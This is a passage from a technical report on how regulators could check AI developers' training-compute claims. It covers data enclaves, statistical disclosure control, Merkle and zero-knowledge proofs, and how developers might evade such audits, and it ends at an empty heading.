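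In 2003, ONS staff devised the framework now called the Five Safes to explain a new enclave to the agency's board. It divides an access decision into five questions, which Desai and colleagues call dimensions. Each dimension is a scale, so a dataset can be more or less safe. The table applies the questions to a regulator's analyst who is checking whether the model in the running example used more than 10^25 FLOP.

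| Dimension | Question | Possible answer for the training log |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | The analyst may check the compute total, but not search for unrelated offences |
| Safe people | Can the users be trusted? | The analyst has training, no ties to competitors, and a waiting period before joining one |
| Safe settings | Does the facility limit unauthorised use? | The analyst uses an offline terminal in a third party's building, which records every file opened |
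| Safe data | Could the data themselves expose a secret? | The analyst sees FLOP, token counts and job labels, with codes in place of the names of data sources |
| Safe outputs | Could the results expose a secret? | The analyst takes out only "over" or "under", unless there are signs of fraud |

The answers depend on the claim being checked. If source names were coded, an analyst could still check a claim about compute, but could not check whether the developer had used a particular collection of books. Desai and colleagues recommend settling the other four dimensions first, then removing only as much detail from the data as the remaining risk requires, because every removal limits what the analyst can find out.

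*The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (Bailie and Gong, 2025) separates the flow of data to the analyst from the flow of results to the public. An enclave lets analysts see detailed data because it strictly controls who takes part and what comes out. A training log would also require a third flow, to the regulator's enforcement staff. They might need the records that suggest fraud, which the public should not see, so the output checker would need separate rules for each audience.

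### How two harmless totals expose one company

Checking each output on its own is not enough, because two outputs that each seem safe can together reveal one company's data. Suppose a regulator publishes the total training compute of the 12 developers on its register, which is 9.60 × 10^25 FLOP. In another report, it gives the total for the 11 that signed a voluntary code, which is 8.82 × 10^25 FLOP. Readers who know which developer did not sign can subtract one total from the other, a method called a differencing attack, and learn that this developer used 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

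Rounding both totals to two digits would give 9.6 × 10^25 and 8.8 × 10^25. A reader could then work out that the developer used between 7 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24, which still shows that it was below the European threshold.

The FSRDCs guard against this by requiring researchers to report the "implicit samples" that their results create. The difference between the two totals in this example is an implicit sample of one company, so a checker would reject the second table. The FSRDCs also track how much output each project has released, so researchers can't avoid extra review by splitting a large request into small ones. To catch every differencing attack, a regulator would have to compare each new output with everything already public, including figures from other agencies.

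The same attack works inside a single log. An analyst could ask for the total tokens from all sources, then for the total without licensed books, and subtract.

### Totals with only a few large contributors

A single published total can also be unsafe. Suppose three developers used 50, 40 and 2 units of compute, and the regulator publishes only the sum, 92. The second developer can subtract its own 40 to get 52, which is 4% above the largest developer's true figure. If the second and third developers share their figures with each other, they can calculate the largest one exactly.

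Statistical agencies use the p% rule to block such tables. It treats a total as unsafe if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest contribution to within p percent. If T is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions, the agency withholds the total when

T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

The left side is what everyone else contributed, which is also the error in the second company's estimate. In the example, the left side is 2. If p is 10, the right side is 5, so the rule blocks the table. The table would pass only if the smaller developers had used at least 5 units between them. A related rule blocks a total if its few largest contributors make up more than a set share, and here the top two account for 98%.

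The Census Bureau keeps some of the numbers in its rules secret, and the p% rule shows why it might want to. Suppose a different set of companies also has a total of 92, and the regulator publishes it because it passes the test with p at 10. The second-largest developer used 40, so it again knows that the others used 52. If it also knows p, it can work out that the smaller companies together used at least a tenth as much as the largest, so the largest used at most 52 ÷ 1.1, or about 47.3 units. Keeping p secret prevents this calculation but also stops developers from checking that the regulator applied the rule.

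Requiring a minimum number of companies per table would not solve the problem. A minimum of three would have allowed the first total to be published, and a minimum of ten would not help if two companies did nearly all the training. Frontier AI has few large developers, so a regulator that followed the p% rule might be unable to publish much about them.

### Noise and the threshold test

Another way to protect a company is differential privacy, the method of adding random noise that LinkedIn required for queries on its data. It sets a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about any one participant. Let A and B be two datasets that differ only in one company's data, and let M be a program that adds noise. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S,

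Pr[M(A) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(B) is in S]

Under differential privacy, replacing one company's data can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. Whoever runs the program chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value means more noise and more privacy. The differencing attack becomes much less useful, because the difference between two noisy totals contains the noise from both. The protection weakens with each answer, so the agency has to limit the sum of the ε values across all its answers. The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for its releases from the 2020 census.

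Adding noise works well for an average across many companies. Suppose 100 developers each used between 0 and 100 units of compute. Changing one developer's figure can move the average by at most 1 unit. With ε set to 1, a standard method adds noise that averages about 1 unit in size, which is a 5% error if the true average is 20. With only three developers, one could move the average by up to about 33 units, so the noise would have to be about 33 times as large.

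Testing whether one developer is above or below a threshold is even harder, because the noise is meant to hide the fact the regulator needs. With ε at 1, the most accurate yes-or-no answer that differential privacy allows is wrong about 27% of the time, and no regulator could base a fine on it. Setting ε to 5 would cut the error rate to 0.7%, but only because the answer would then reveal almost for certain which side of the threshold the developer was on.

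### Judgement or measurement

Culnane and colleagues argue that the Five Safes framework has no objective standard for deciding what is safe. An organisation can go through all five categories and declare its data safe without strong protection, because the framework does not favour cryptography or differential privacy over weaker methods. They also object that the framework treats risk as fixed, although data published later can make an old output revealing.

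Supporters have compared the five dimensions to the sliders on a graphic equaliser, where strict control of one can make up for loose control of another. Culnane and colleagues think a house of cards is a better comparison. A failure in "safe people" can bring down the others, since a dishonest researcher can misdescribe the project and, when working remotely, photograph the screen.

Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, call part of this criticism a straw man, because it takes "safe" as an absolute standard when the framework treats it as a scale. They accept that organisations can use the framework as a box-ticking exercise, but blame the organisations for this. They also defend the framework's subjectivity. The value of a project and the security of a room have no common unit, and even precise-looking estimates of risk rest on guesses about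 an attacker's motives, time and other sources of information. In their view, admitting this subjectivity makes organisations collect evidence and agree on a judgement.

Green and Ritchie's reply is fair on the meaning of "safe", but it does not fully answer the "house of cards" criticism, because they agree that the dimensions affect each other. Desai and colleagues had called the dimensions' independence essential, though mainly so that people could discuss one question at a time.

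How much judgement is acceptable also depends on who bears the loss. Desai and colleagues prefer to let a trained checker release a harmless table that breaks a rule of thumb, or block a risky one that meets it. This suits academic research, which produces many kinds of output. A check on a training log produces only a few kinds, and a developer has good reason to want fixed rules for them that it can read beforehand. The analyst and the purpose of the visit would still require judgement.

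### The wall between statistics and enforcement

Green and Ritchie limit their account to research uses, so a regulator would be applying the framework well beyond the uses they cover. For Bailie and Gong, a flow of information is statistical if the sender intends it to describe a population rather than the particular entities it came from. A regulator's threshold test, by contrast, is about one particular developer.

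American law lets agencies use information collected under a CIPSEA pledge only for statistical purposes. The definitions in the U.S. Code's *Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency* exclude regulatory use, law enforcement use and release under FOIA from those purposes. If a researcher in an enclave found that a company had trained a model above a legal threshold, they could not tell the regulator. The FSRDCs count even revealing that a company is in the data as a disclosure.

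The Federal Trade Commission once tried to get around census secrecy by demanding a paper company's own file copies of its census reports. In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the secrecy law did not protect those copies. Congress changed the law the following year. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* explains that census reports, including the copies companies keep, are now inadmissible as evidence without the company's consent. Agencies can still demand a company's ordinary business records, which have no such protection.

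British confidentiality law has more exceptions. The 2007 Act allows disclosure for a criminal investigation, under a court order, or to an intelligence service in the interests of national security.

Barring the use of statistical data against the companies that supply it also makes the data better. A company has less reason to lie on a form that nobody can use against it, and Congress found that declining trust in confidentiality pledges makes statistics less accurate and less complete. A developer that gives a regulator access to its training log could be fined for what is in it, so a dishonest developer has a reason to leave training steps out, and oaths and output checks don't remove that reason.

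A government could have a statistical agency collect compute totals from all developers under a CIPSEA pledge, to help legislators choose a threshold, and have the regulator separately demand the logs it needs for enforcement. CIPSEA already requires statistical agencies to distinguish any data they collect for nonstatistical purposes and to warn the public before collecting it. Developers would then know which of their filings could be used against them. But if a developer gave the two bodies different totals, the statistical agency could not tell the regulator.

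## Merkle proofs of single records and of totals

In a data enclave, the developer has to trust analysts not to use what they remember. Cryptography can reduce what analysts see. The developer commits once to its whole training log with a single short value and keeps the log itself. When a regulator questions a claim, the developer discloses only the records or totals needed to check it, with a proof that they come from the committed log.

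The regulator can check this proof on an ordinary laptop, without relying on an auditor or a chip maker. Other regulators can check it too, and the developer can use the same commitment to answer questions that nobody had thought of when training began.

### A tree of four records

A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many records in pairs until one hash, the root, is left. Suppose a log has four records of 12, 14, 11 and 13 million tokens. To keep the arithmetic easy, let the hash of a record be the remainder after dividing the square of its token count, in millions, by 97. Let the hash of a pair be the remainder after dividing 10 × left hash + 3 × right hash by 97.

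```
                17
              /    \
            88      68
           /  \    /  \
         47    2  24   72
          |    |   |    |
         12   14  11   13
```

The developer lodges the root, 17, with someone who can later vouch for its date. To show that the third record holds 11, it gives the verifier that record and two hashes, 72 and 88. The verifier then works up the tree:

- 11² = 121, remainder 24
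- 10 × 24 + 3 × 72 = 456, remainder 68
- 10 × 88 + 3 × 68 = 1,084, remainder 17

The result matches the root. If the developer had claimed 10 instead of 11, the verifier would have got 66. The two hashes, 72 and 88, are the inclusion proof.

A false record of 86 would also have passed, because its square leaves the same remainder as 11². Such matches are easy to find when a hash has only 97 possible values, but infeasible to find with SHA-256, which has 2^256. *Broken Proofs of Solvency in Blockchain Custodial Wallets and Exchanges* (Chalkias, Chatzigiannis and Ji, 2022) reports that some cryptocurrency firms accidentally weakened this protection by cutting their hashes to 8 bytes. A cheat then needs only a few billion tries to find two records with the same hash, and can commit to one and later reveal the other.

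### Twenty hashes for a million records

The log in the running example has 2^20 records, so the verifier has to combine hashes 20 times to reach the root. An inclusion proof therefore contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Doubling the length of the log would add only one hash to the proof.

The IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, has published a verification algorithm. For a log of exactly 2^20 records, it reduces to the following steps, where H is the hash function and i is the record's position, counting from 0.

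```
r = H(0x00, record)
for each hash p in the proof, from the bottom up:
    if i is odd:   r = H(0x01, p, r)
    if i is even:  r = H(0x01, r, p)
    i = i / 2, rounded down
accept if the proof has 20 hashes and r equals the root
```

The codes 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes that distinguish records from pairs. Without them, a developer could present two hashes from inside the tree as if they were a record. The full algorithm also covers logs whose length is not a power of two, where some proofs are shorter. With seven records, for example, the last one needs two hashes and the others need three.

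### What an inclusion proof gives away

Opening a record shows it to the verifier, who can work out N and D from one complete record in the running example. The developer can avoid this by committing to each field separately, so that it can open the data source without revealing the token count. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell) defines a standard way to do this for signed data such as digital identity documents.

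The verifier also needs the record's position, which reveals its date. The example run produced about 38,000 records a day for between 27 and 28 days, so record 400,000 comes from the eleventh day. Developers often save their best data for the end of training, so a competitor that learned when a source appeared could guess how highly the developer rates it.

The number of hashes in a proof indicates the log's length. A proof of 20 hashes for an early record means that the log has between 524,289 and 1,048,576 records, and the IETF's algorithm requires the exact number. The developer could hide the length by padding the log to a standard size, such as 2^24 records, with dummy records whose FLOP value is zero. Each proof would then take 768 bytes.

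If an escrow agent stores unopened records in encrypted form, their sizes can also reveal information. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, warns that a larger record may reveal what kind of event it describes, and proposes fixed-size evidence.

A leaked proof is also more useful to a competitor than a leaked memo, which might be a forgery, because anyone with the root can confirm that the record is in the developer's log.

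### Guessing the neighbour

Every inclusion proof contains the hash of a neighbouring record, which the developer did not mean to reveal. Suppose each record consists of a step number and the name of a source, and the developer opens record 400,000. The proof includes the hash of record 400,001. A competitor that obtains the proof can see the format from the opened record and try every public dataset it knows of:

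```
for each name in a list of public datasets:
    if H(0x00, "step=400001; source=" + name) equals the neighbour's hash:
        print name
```

With a list of 100,000 names, this dictionary attack takes less than a second. Adding the token count to the record would not help much. With 20 million possible counts, there are 2 × 10^12 combinations. A gaming graphics card can try more than 10 billion a second, so the attack would take a few minutes.

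The developer can prevent this attack by adding a random salt to each record before hashing it. Each record needs its own salt, because the developer reveals the salt whenever it opens a record. The developer can derive all the salts from one secret key and the record numbers, so it needs to store only the key. If it loses the key, it can no longer open any record, so leaving a copy in escrow would be sensible.

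### Proving that a source is absent

An inclusion proof cannot show that a collection of books was absent from the training data. To show that, the developer can build a second tree over an alphabetical list of its sources. Suppose the list is Amazon reviews, Common Crawl, GitHub and Wikipedia, and a publisher asks about Books3, a collection of pirated books. The developer opens the entries for Amazon reviews and Common Crawl, which are next to each other in the tree. Books3 would come between them alphabetically, so it is not on the list.

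This non-inclusion proof reveals two of the developer's sources to the publisher. If the publisher then asked about a dataset beginning with D, it would learn about GitHub as well, and a few more questions would expose the whole list. The publisher also has to know that the list is in alphabetical order. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could put Books3 after Wikipedia and use the same two neighbours to make it appear absent.

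Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, solve both problems. In their tree, each entry has an address that determines its path from the root, so there is only one place where it could be. The developer calculates the address with a verifiable random function (VRF), which works like a hash with a secret key, and stores a salted hash of the entry there:

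address = H(VRF(key, entry))

leaf = H(entry, salt)

Only the developer can calculate the VRF, so a competitor can't look up the addresses of well-known datasets, as it could with ordinary hashes. Each entry has only one valid VRF output, and the developer can prove it correct without revealing the key. The developer therefore can't send the publisher to the wrong address.

When the publisher asks about Books3, the developer calculates its address, proves that the address is correct, and shows that the tree has no entry there. The publisher sees only random-looking addresses and salted hashes. Cryptographers call this structure a zero-knowledge set. The depth of the paths may still suggest roughly how many entries the tree has.

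Meiklejohn and colleagues timed commitments and proofs using code from a registry developed for WhatsApp. Committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and proving or checking one entry took tens of microseconds. The program ran out of memory beyond that size, but they thought that disk storage would allow billions or tens of billions of entries. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the running example contains 13 billion documents, and committing to them all at the same speed would take about three and a half hours.

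They also suggest a more modest use. A company that fine-tunes an image model on a few hundred pictures could prove that it added no copyrighted ones, and leave questions about the original model to others.

Sharma's *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (2026) considers a bank that suspects a company of training a model on stolen customer records. The bank commits to its own records using a zero-knowledge set, and an auditor checks each training sample against them without seeing the data. Each check adds 20 kilobytes and 4.5 milliseconds, however large the dataset. Checking 13 billion documents would add 260 terabytes and take nearly two years on one machine, so the method suits small models better than frontier ones.

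Sharma also points out that the protocol commits to the training data in two formats without enforcing that both contain the same data. The developer's two trees have the same weakness, because Books3 could be in the log but missing from the list of sources. A verifier could open some of the log's records and check that their sources are on the list, though the result would depend on who picked the records.

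### Near-copies

Two texts that differ by one comma have unrelated hashes. A developer that removed the page numbers from a book before training on it could truthfully prove that the publisher's file was absent from the training data. Shen and colleagues mention searching for phrases or approximate matches as a way around this problem.

A developer could build such a search into a commitment by converting all text to lower case, stripping the punctuation and committing to every overlapping passage of 50 words. The running example would have about 10 trillion such passages, which is too many. The developer could keep only those whose hash ends in ten zero bits, or about one in a thousand. This would leave about 10 billion entries, and a 100,000-word book would still have around a hundred passages to look for. A publisher could apply the same rule to its own book and ask about each passage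 the rule selects. The search would still miss paraphrases and translations, and a match on a famous quotation would not show that the developer had used the book it came from.

### Adding up a log

A compute claim depends on every record in the log, but opening them all would give away everything else.

A cryptocurrency exchange that has lost its customers' coins has a reason to understate how much it owes, just as a developer near a threshold has a reason to understate its computation. Greg Maxwell proposed a solution for exchanges in 2013, according to Princeton CITP's blog post on the *Provisions* paper. In his design, now known as a Merkle sum tree, each node holds a sum as well as a hash. In the four-record example, the two middle nodes would hold 26 and 24, and the root would hold 50.

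To prove that the third record is in the total, the developer shows its neighbour's value, 13, and the other subtotal, 26. The verifier adds these to the record's own value, 11, and gets 50. In the running example, the same kind of proof would reveal the neighbour's FLOP, the subtotals of increasingly large groups up to half the log, and the exact compute total. If the developer had increased the number of tokens per step during the run, the verifier could tell from the subtotals roughly when the increase happened.

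*Provisions* (Dagher, Bünz and colleagues, 2015) notes that some exchanges cited leaks of this kind as a reason to use a trusted auditor instead.

In Maxwell's version of the sum tree, the hash at each node covers the combined sum but not the two amounts that make it up, so an exchange could understate what it owes. If it owed two customers 12 and 14 coins, it could enter a sum of 14, then tell the first customer that the neighbour had 2 coins and the second that the neighbour had none. Both checks would pass, but the total would be 12 coins too low. Including the two amounts separately in the hash prevents this.

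### Commitments that add up

Dagher and colleagues hide the amounts with Pedersen commitments, which anyone can add together without opening them. To commit to a number m, the developer picks a random number r and calculates

com(m) = g^m × h^r

where g and h are fixed public values. In a small example, let g = 4 and h = 9, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 107. Committing to 12 with r = 5 gives 89, and committing to 14 with r = 7 gives 105. Anyone can multiply the two commitments to get 9,345, which leaves a remainder of 36. Committing to 26 with r = 12 also gives 36, because multiplying powers adds their exponents.

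The commitment 89 doesn't reveal the number 12, because committing to 14 with r = 8 also gives 89. In this toy version, a dishonest developer could find that second pair of values and claim the number was 14. Real schemes prevent this by using a group with about 2^256 elements and choosing g and h so that nobody knows which power of g equals h. Dagher and colleagues derive h from a hash of the word "Provisions", so that nobody can choose h as a known power of g.

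The developer in the running example commits to the FLOP in each record, and the verifier multiplies the 2^20 commitments together. The result, Z, is a commitment to the compute total C. The verifier can then calculate

g^(10^25) ÷ Z = g^(10^25 − C) × h^(−R)

where R is the sum of the random numbers. This is a commitment to the margin below the threshold, 10^25 − C, which is 2.2 × 10^24 in the example. The developer has to show that the margin is not negative, without revealing it. Dagher and colleagues use the same approach for an exchange that owns more than it owes.

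### Proving that the total is under 10^25

A range proof shows that a committed number lies between two limits. Here the developer proves that

0 ≤ 10^25 − C < 2^84

The upper limit, 2^84 or about 1.9 × 10^25, is the first power of two above the threshold. If the developer had used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the margin would be −10^24. Exponents in the group wrap around like the hours on a clock, so this negative number would be equivalent to one close to 10^77, and the developer could not prove that it was below 2^84.

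The simplest range proof uses binary digits. The developer writes the margin as

10^25 − C = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … + 2^83 b₈₃

The prover commits to each of the margin's 84 binary digits and gives a short zero-knowledge proof for each that it is 0 or 1. The verifier combines these commitments, weighting each by its power of two, and checks that the result matches the commitment to the margin. This shows that the margin is at least 0 and less than 2^84.

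Each record also needs a range proof. Otherwise the developer could add a record with a FLOP value of minus 3 × 10^24 to bring an excessive total under the threshold. A limit of 2^64 per record would leave room for the example's 7.4 × 10^18. The sum of 2^20 such records is below 2^84, so it can't wrap around. *A Survey on Zero Knowledge Range Proofs and Applications* (2019) gives the same reason for keeping the range much smaller than the group.

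The original method for these proofs needed almost 18 gigabytes for an exchange with 2 million customers, including more than 13 for the range proofs. In *Bulletproofs*, Bünz, Bootle and colleagues (2018) cut the size of a range proof to 2 log₂(n) + 9 elements, where n is the number of binary digits, and showed how to combine many proofs into one. They calculated that the exchange's range proofs would take less than 2 kilobytes, and the commitments another 62 megabytes.

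By the same method, the running example would need about 35 megabytes of commitments and 2 kilobytes of range proofs. The time to make and check the proofs still grows with the number of records.

The developer can use the same method for claims about shares. To show that at most a fifth of its tokens came from code, it commits to the total tokens and the code tokens in each record, and proves that

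(all tokens) − 5 × (code tokens) ≥ 0

If 2 trillion of the 13 trillion tokens were code, the left side would be 3 trillion, and the verifier would learn only that this value was not negative. Checking that each record's FLOP equals 6N times its tokens needs another zero-knowledge proof, because Pedersen commitments let the verifier add hidden numbers but not multiply them.

Other industries could also use proofs of totals. *Transparent Electricity Pricing with Privacy* (2021) describes a Merkle tree of commitments that lets an electricity retailer's customers check that a hidden total includes their own amounts. A proposal published by ZKProof suggests applying liability proofs to banks, gambling companies and counts of user reports about hate speech.

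### A training step has no customer

Like any commitment, a Merkle root does not show that the log is true, so a developer that left out training steps before committing could still pass the range proof. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest confirming that a commitment matches the data used in training by letting a trusted regulator see the data, running the training inside a trusted execution environment, or giving a zero-knowledge proof of the training.

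An exchange's customers provide a partial check against omitted balances, because each customer knows their own balance and can complain if it is missing from the tree. If even a small share of customers check, and the exchange can't predict which ones, it takes a large risk by leaving anyone out. AI developers' records lack this check because nobody outside the developer knows how much computation a given training step used, or even that it took place.

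Even for exchanges, the check fails if a customer helps with the fraud. In *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities*, Mohamed and Karame (2026) describe an insolvent exchange that secretly agrees with a customer to record their balance as zero before an audit, and in return promises to let them withdraw first. The customer risks nothing, because they can still complain later as if they were a victim. Mohamed and Karame propose accepting a balance change only if the customer has signed it, so a customer who agrees to a zero balance gives up the right to complain.

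A training log could also have signatures if someone independent of the developer observed the computation. For example, a cloud company could sign a record of the hours it rented out chips, and a verifier could compare those hours with the log. Speed would probably not be an obstacle, since Mohamed and Karame's prototype handled 369 updates a second for about 65,000 users, while the run in the example produces one record every 2.3 seconds. It would be harder to find a signer for a developer that owns its chips and data centres.

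## Zero-knowledge proofs about a training run

A developer that leaves training steps out of its log can still prove a total for the rest. To rule out omissions, the verifier needs evidence that the recorded steps, run in order, turn the initial parameters into the finished model. Each step starts from the parameters the previous one produced, so a missing step leaves a gap. The verifier can look for gaps by repeating some of the training, which requires access to the data and the model. Zero-knowledge proofs could allow the same check without revealing either.

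### Rerunning part of the training

In the method Choi and colleagues proposed in 2023, the verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints from the training transcript, repeats the training between them and compares the result with the second checkpoint. The verifier has to accept small differences, because chips do not round identically from one run to the next. It also can't repeat all the training, since a government would then need as much computation for audits as all AI developers use for training.

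They therefore looked for a test that took less computation and could cover every checkpoint, so that only suspicious stretches of training would need rerunning. They found that a model briefly overfits to text it has just seen. Its error on that text falls below its error on similar unseen text, and the gap then shrinks. The verifier can sample 1% of the text that the developer says it used between two checkpoints and check whether the gap is largest at the second checkpoint. The 1.3% added computation covers these tests but no reruns.

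The method was tested on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens. It exposed transcripts that spliced two runs together and checkpoints that were only averages of real ones. It also flagged stretches where the developer had skipped some of the data it claimed to use. It could not detect secretly added data directly, because the verifier does not know which text to test, but the parameters moved unusually far between checkpoints when the developer added 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more data as computer code. Small additions in a few places would escape both the text tests and the check on parameter movement, so the method can't yet detect copyright violations.

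The developer in the running example would have to hide 28% more training to reach the European threshold. If it spread the extra training evenly over the run, the verifier could expose it by rerunning almost any stretch. The verifier would still need the data and the model, but Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer might hand over only hashes and supply the files on a secure cluster during the check, in effect a clean room.

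### Turning a training step into equations

To prove a calculation without showing it, the developer writes it as equations between hidden numbers, commits to the numbers and proves that they satisfy every equation. Take rounded division. To prove that b is a ÷ c rounded to the nearest whole number, the developer supplies a remainder r and proves that

2a + c = 2c × b + r, where 0 ≤ r < 2c

For 17 ÷ 5, the left side is 39. If b is 3, the remainder is 9, which is allowed. If the developer claimed 4, the remainder would have to be −1, and if it claimed 2, 19. Both are out of range, so only 3 passes.

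Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, applied this approach to small neural networks. Their system, ZkAudit, has two stages. In the first, the developer commits to every training example, uses public random numbers to fix the order of the data, and trains the model. The developer then commits to the final parameters and publishes proofs that each batch of data changed the parameters as the training method requires. The chain of proofs begins with random parameters or a public model, so the developer cannot hide an undeclared training step.

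In the second stage, an auditor sends a program that answers a question, such as whether any training image closely resembles a photographer's work. The developer runs it on the committed data and parameters and publishes the answer with a proof. This serves the same purpose as a clean room but doesn't require anyone to trust a chip maker.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues measured how long it takes to prove single training steps and used the results to estimate the cost of proving whole training runs. For MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million parameters, proving one step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. For a film recommender with about a million parameters, one step took between 3 and 24 seconds. Checking a proof took about 10 milliseconds or less.

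| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Prove the fine-tuning of an image classifier, within 1% of normal accuracy | from $282 |
| Compare 1,020 training images with a copyright holder's image | $108 |
| Check whether the recommender ranks a film unfairly low | $0.42 to $10.59 |
| Train the recommender twice, with one change, and compare the results | $8,456 |

These prices do not apply to language models. A MobileNet step on one image takes roughly 2 billion FLOP, so at the fastest of these speeds, one machine would need about six billion years to prove the training run in this report's example. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues expected that folding many similar steps into one proof would cut costs at least tenfold, but the proof would still take hundreds of millions of years.

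ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture, and therefore N. The public list of commitments has one entry for each training example, so a competitor could count the entries and estimate D. N and D are two of the secrets that the developer in the running example most wants to keep.

### Proofs for fine-tuned language models

Proving training is substantially harder than proving a single use of a model, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), because training takes far longer, carries its state from step to step and often involves randomness. Work on language models has therefore concentrated on fine-tuning, especially with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small additional matrices. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that VeriLoRA, a system for proving LoRA fine-tuning, takes about 250 seconds to prove a single step for a model with 13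 billion parameters. At that rate, a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take about three days to prove.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per LoRA step on 2,048 tokens. The final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes, and a verifier can check it in less than 0.2 seconds. The system also counts how much each data source contributes and proves that none exceeds its quota, which could support a claim that at most a fifth of the tokens came from code. Adapting the arithmetic to the proof made the model slightly worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity by 2 to 3%.

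Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, describe a scheme in which an authority signs a description of the dataset. The developer multiplies the changes in the model's parameters by numbers derived from the signature, and proves that it did the multiplication correctly, but does not prove the training steps. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 800 medical questions. They report proof times of 0.8 to 1.5 seconds on a laptop, but their comparison with other systems gives 122 seconds, and they list identical times for two different experiments.

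The larger problem is that the proof does not show that the signed dataset produced the model. The scheme prevents forged signatures and wrong arithmetic, but a developer could do the same multiplication with parameters trained on other data and the signature of a dataset it never used, and the proof would still pass.

### Spot checks on a full training run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a five-stage design for verifying the full training of frontier models. To make this practical, they prove only a random sample of the work.

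1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers a detailed specification of the training step, the dataset and the initial parameters. The specification itself stays private.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the specification.
3. During training, the chips calculate Merkle roots of six intermediate results in each layer at every step, and the developer adds these to a public chain of hashes. An independent device records the traffic between machines.
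4. When the chain is complete, the auditor signs its last hash and then reveals a random seed, to which it committed before training. The seed decides which steps, layers and individual numbers the developer has to prove.
5. The developer reruns the chosen steps and proves that the chosen numbers are correct.

The order of the fourth stage matters because a developer that knew the seed during training could cheat on the steps that nobody would check.

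The developer runs a public checker program in a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which keeps the program's inputs hidden and produces a proof that it ran correctly. Suppose one machine in the cluster multiplies the inputs 3 and 2 by the parameters 4 and −1, gets 12 − 2 = 10, and sends the result to a second machine. The checker confirms that all five numbers belong to the committed roots, that the arithmetic gives 10, and that 10 appears in the right place in the recorded message. The auditor receives only a pass and a proof of about 200 kilobytes.

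The developer's chips do the heavy calculation outside the zkVM, which checks only the sampled numbers. If 1% of the numbers in a table are wrong, the chance that 4,605 random samples miss all of them is 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20.

ZkAudit and similar systems replace the chips' usual floating-point arithmetic with arithmetic better suited to the proof, so they verify a slightly different calculation from the one a frontier developer would run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to check the original floating-point calculation, including its rounding. This is difficult because the order in which a chip adds numbers affects the result. If a chip keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The developer must therefore make its chips add numbers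 in a fixed order, which slows training.

### The network witness

The independent device guards against an invented log. When thousands of chips train one model, the machines holding them exchange data at every step, and a tap on the cables can hash those messages as they pass. The check is stronger if the auditor owns the tap. Programmable network cards in the developer's own machines can do the hashing instead, but then everyone has to trust the cards' manufacturer and signed software.

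In the arrangement that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues tested, each chip holds a slice of the model and sends it to the others when they need it, so in a large cluster the model's parameters, which are very sensitive, would pass through the tap. The developer has to be sure that the tap releases only hashes, and the auditor has to be sure that the developer hasn't tampered with it. The paper's security analysis leaves open what happens if someone compromises the tap or if it colludes with the developer.

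An open, verified version of the tap does not exist yet. It would have to hash at least 400 gigabits per second, and engineers would need a fixed way to match the bytes on the cable to the numbers in the log, because the communication software arranges the data differently depending on its settings. Neither version can capture traffic between chips inside the same machine.

### Hiding 28% more training

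Suppose the developer in the running example declares 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP but actually trains up to 10^25. If it ran extra steps, the witness would count more exchanges than the log has steps. If it used a larger model, its parameter tables would have the wrong shape, and one check would reveal this. If it trained on undeclared text, about 22% of the steps would use data that is missing from the committed dataset. Each random check would then have a 78% chance of finding nothing wrong, and 19 checks would catch the developer with a probability of

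1 − 0.78^19 ≈ 99%

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking only a claim about compute would cost $15,000 to $25,000 for a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's dense 405-billion-parameter model. Proving 500 to 1,000 complete training steps would cost $7 million to $14 million.

These calculations assume that the hidden training passes through the watched cables. The developer could instead copy the half-trained parameters to another data centre, train them there for 300,000 steps, and bring them back as if a single step had produced them. Only one step in a million would then be false, and an auditor who checked 1,000 steps would have about a 0.1% chance of picking that one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that a single well-placed false step would usually go undetected.

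The older work by Choi and colleagues suggests a remedy. The 300,000 hidden steps would probably have moved the parameters much further than usual, so the auditor could require a proof that the parameters moved only a normal distance between each pair of checkpoints.

The developer could use a similar trick at the start of training by presenting secretly trained parameters as the initial ones. The new design commits to the initial parameters but leaves proof of their origin to a later upgrade. Choi and colleagues generate the initial parameters from a random seed that depends on the dataset's hash, so the developer has almost no choice over them.

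### Measured and estimated costs

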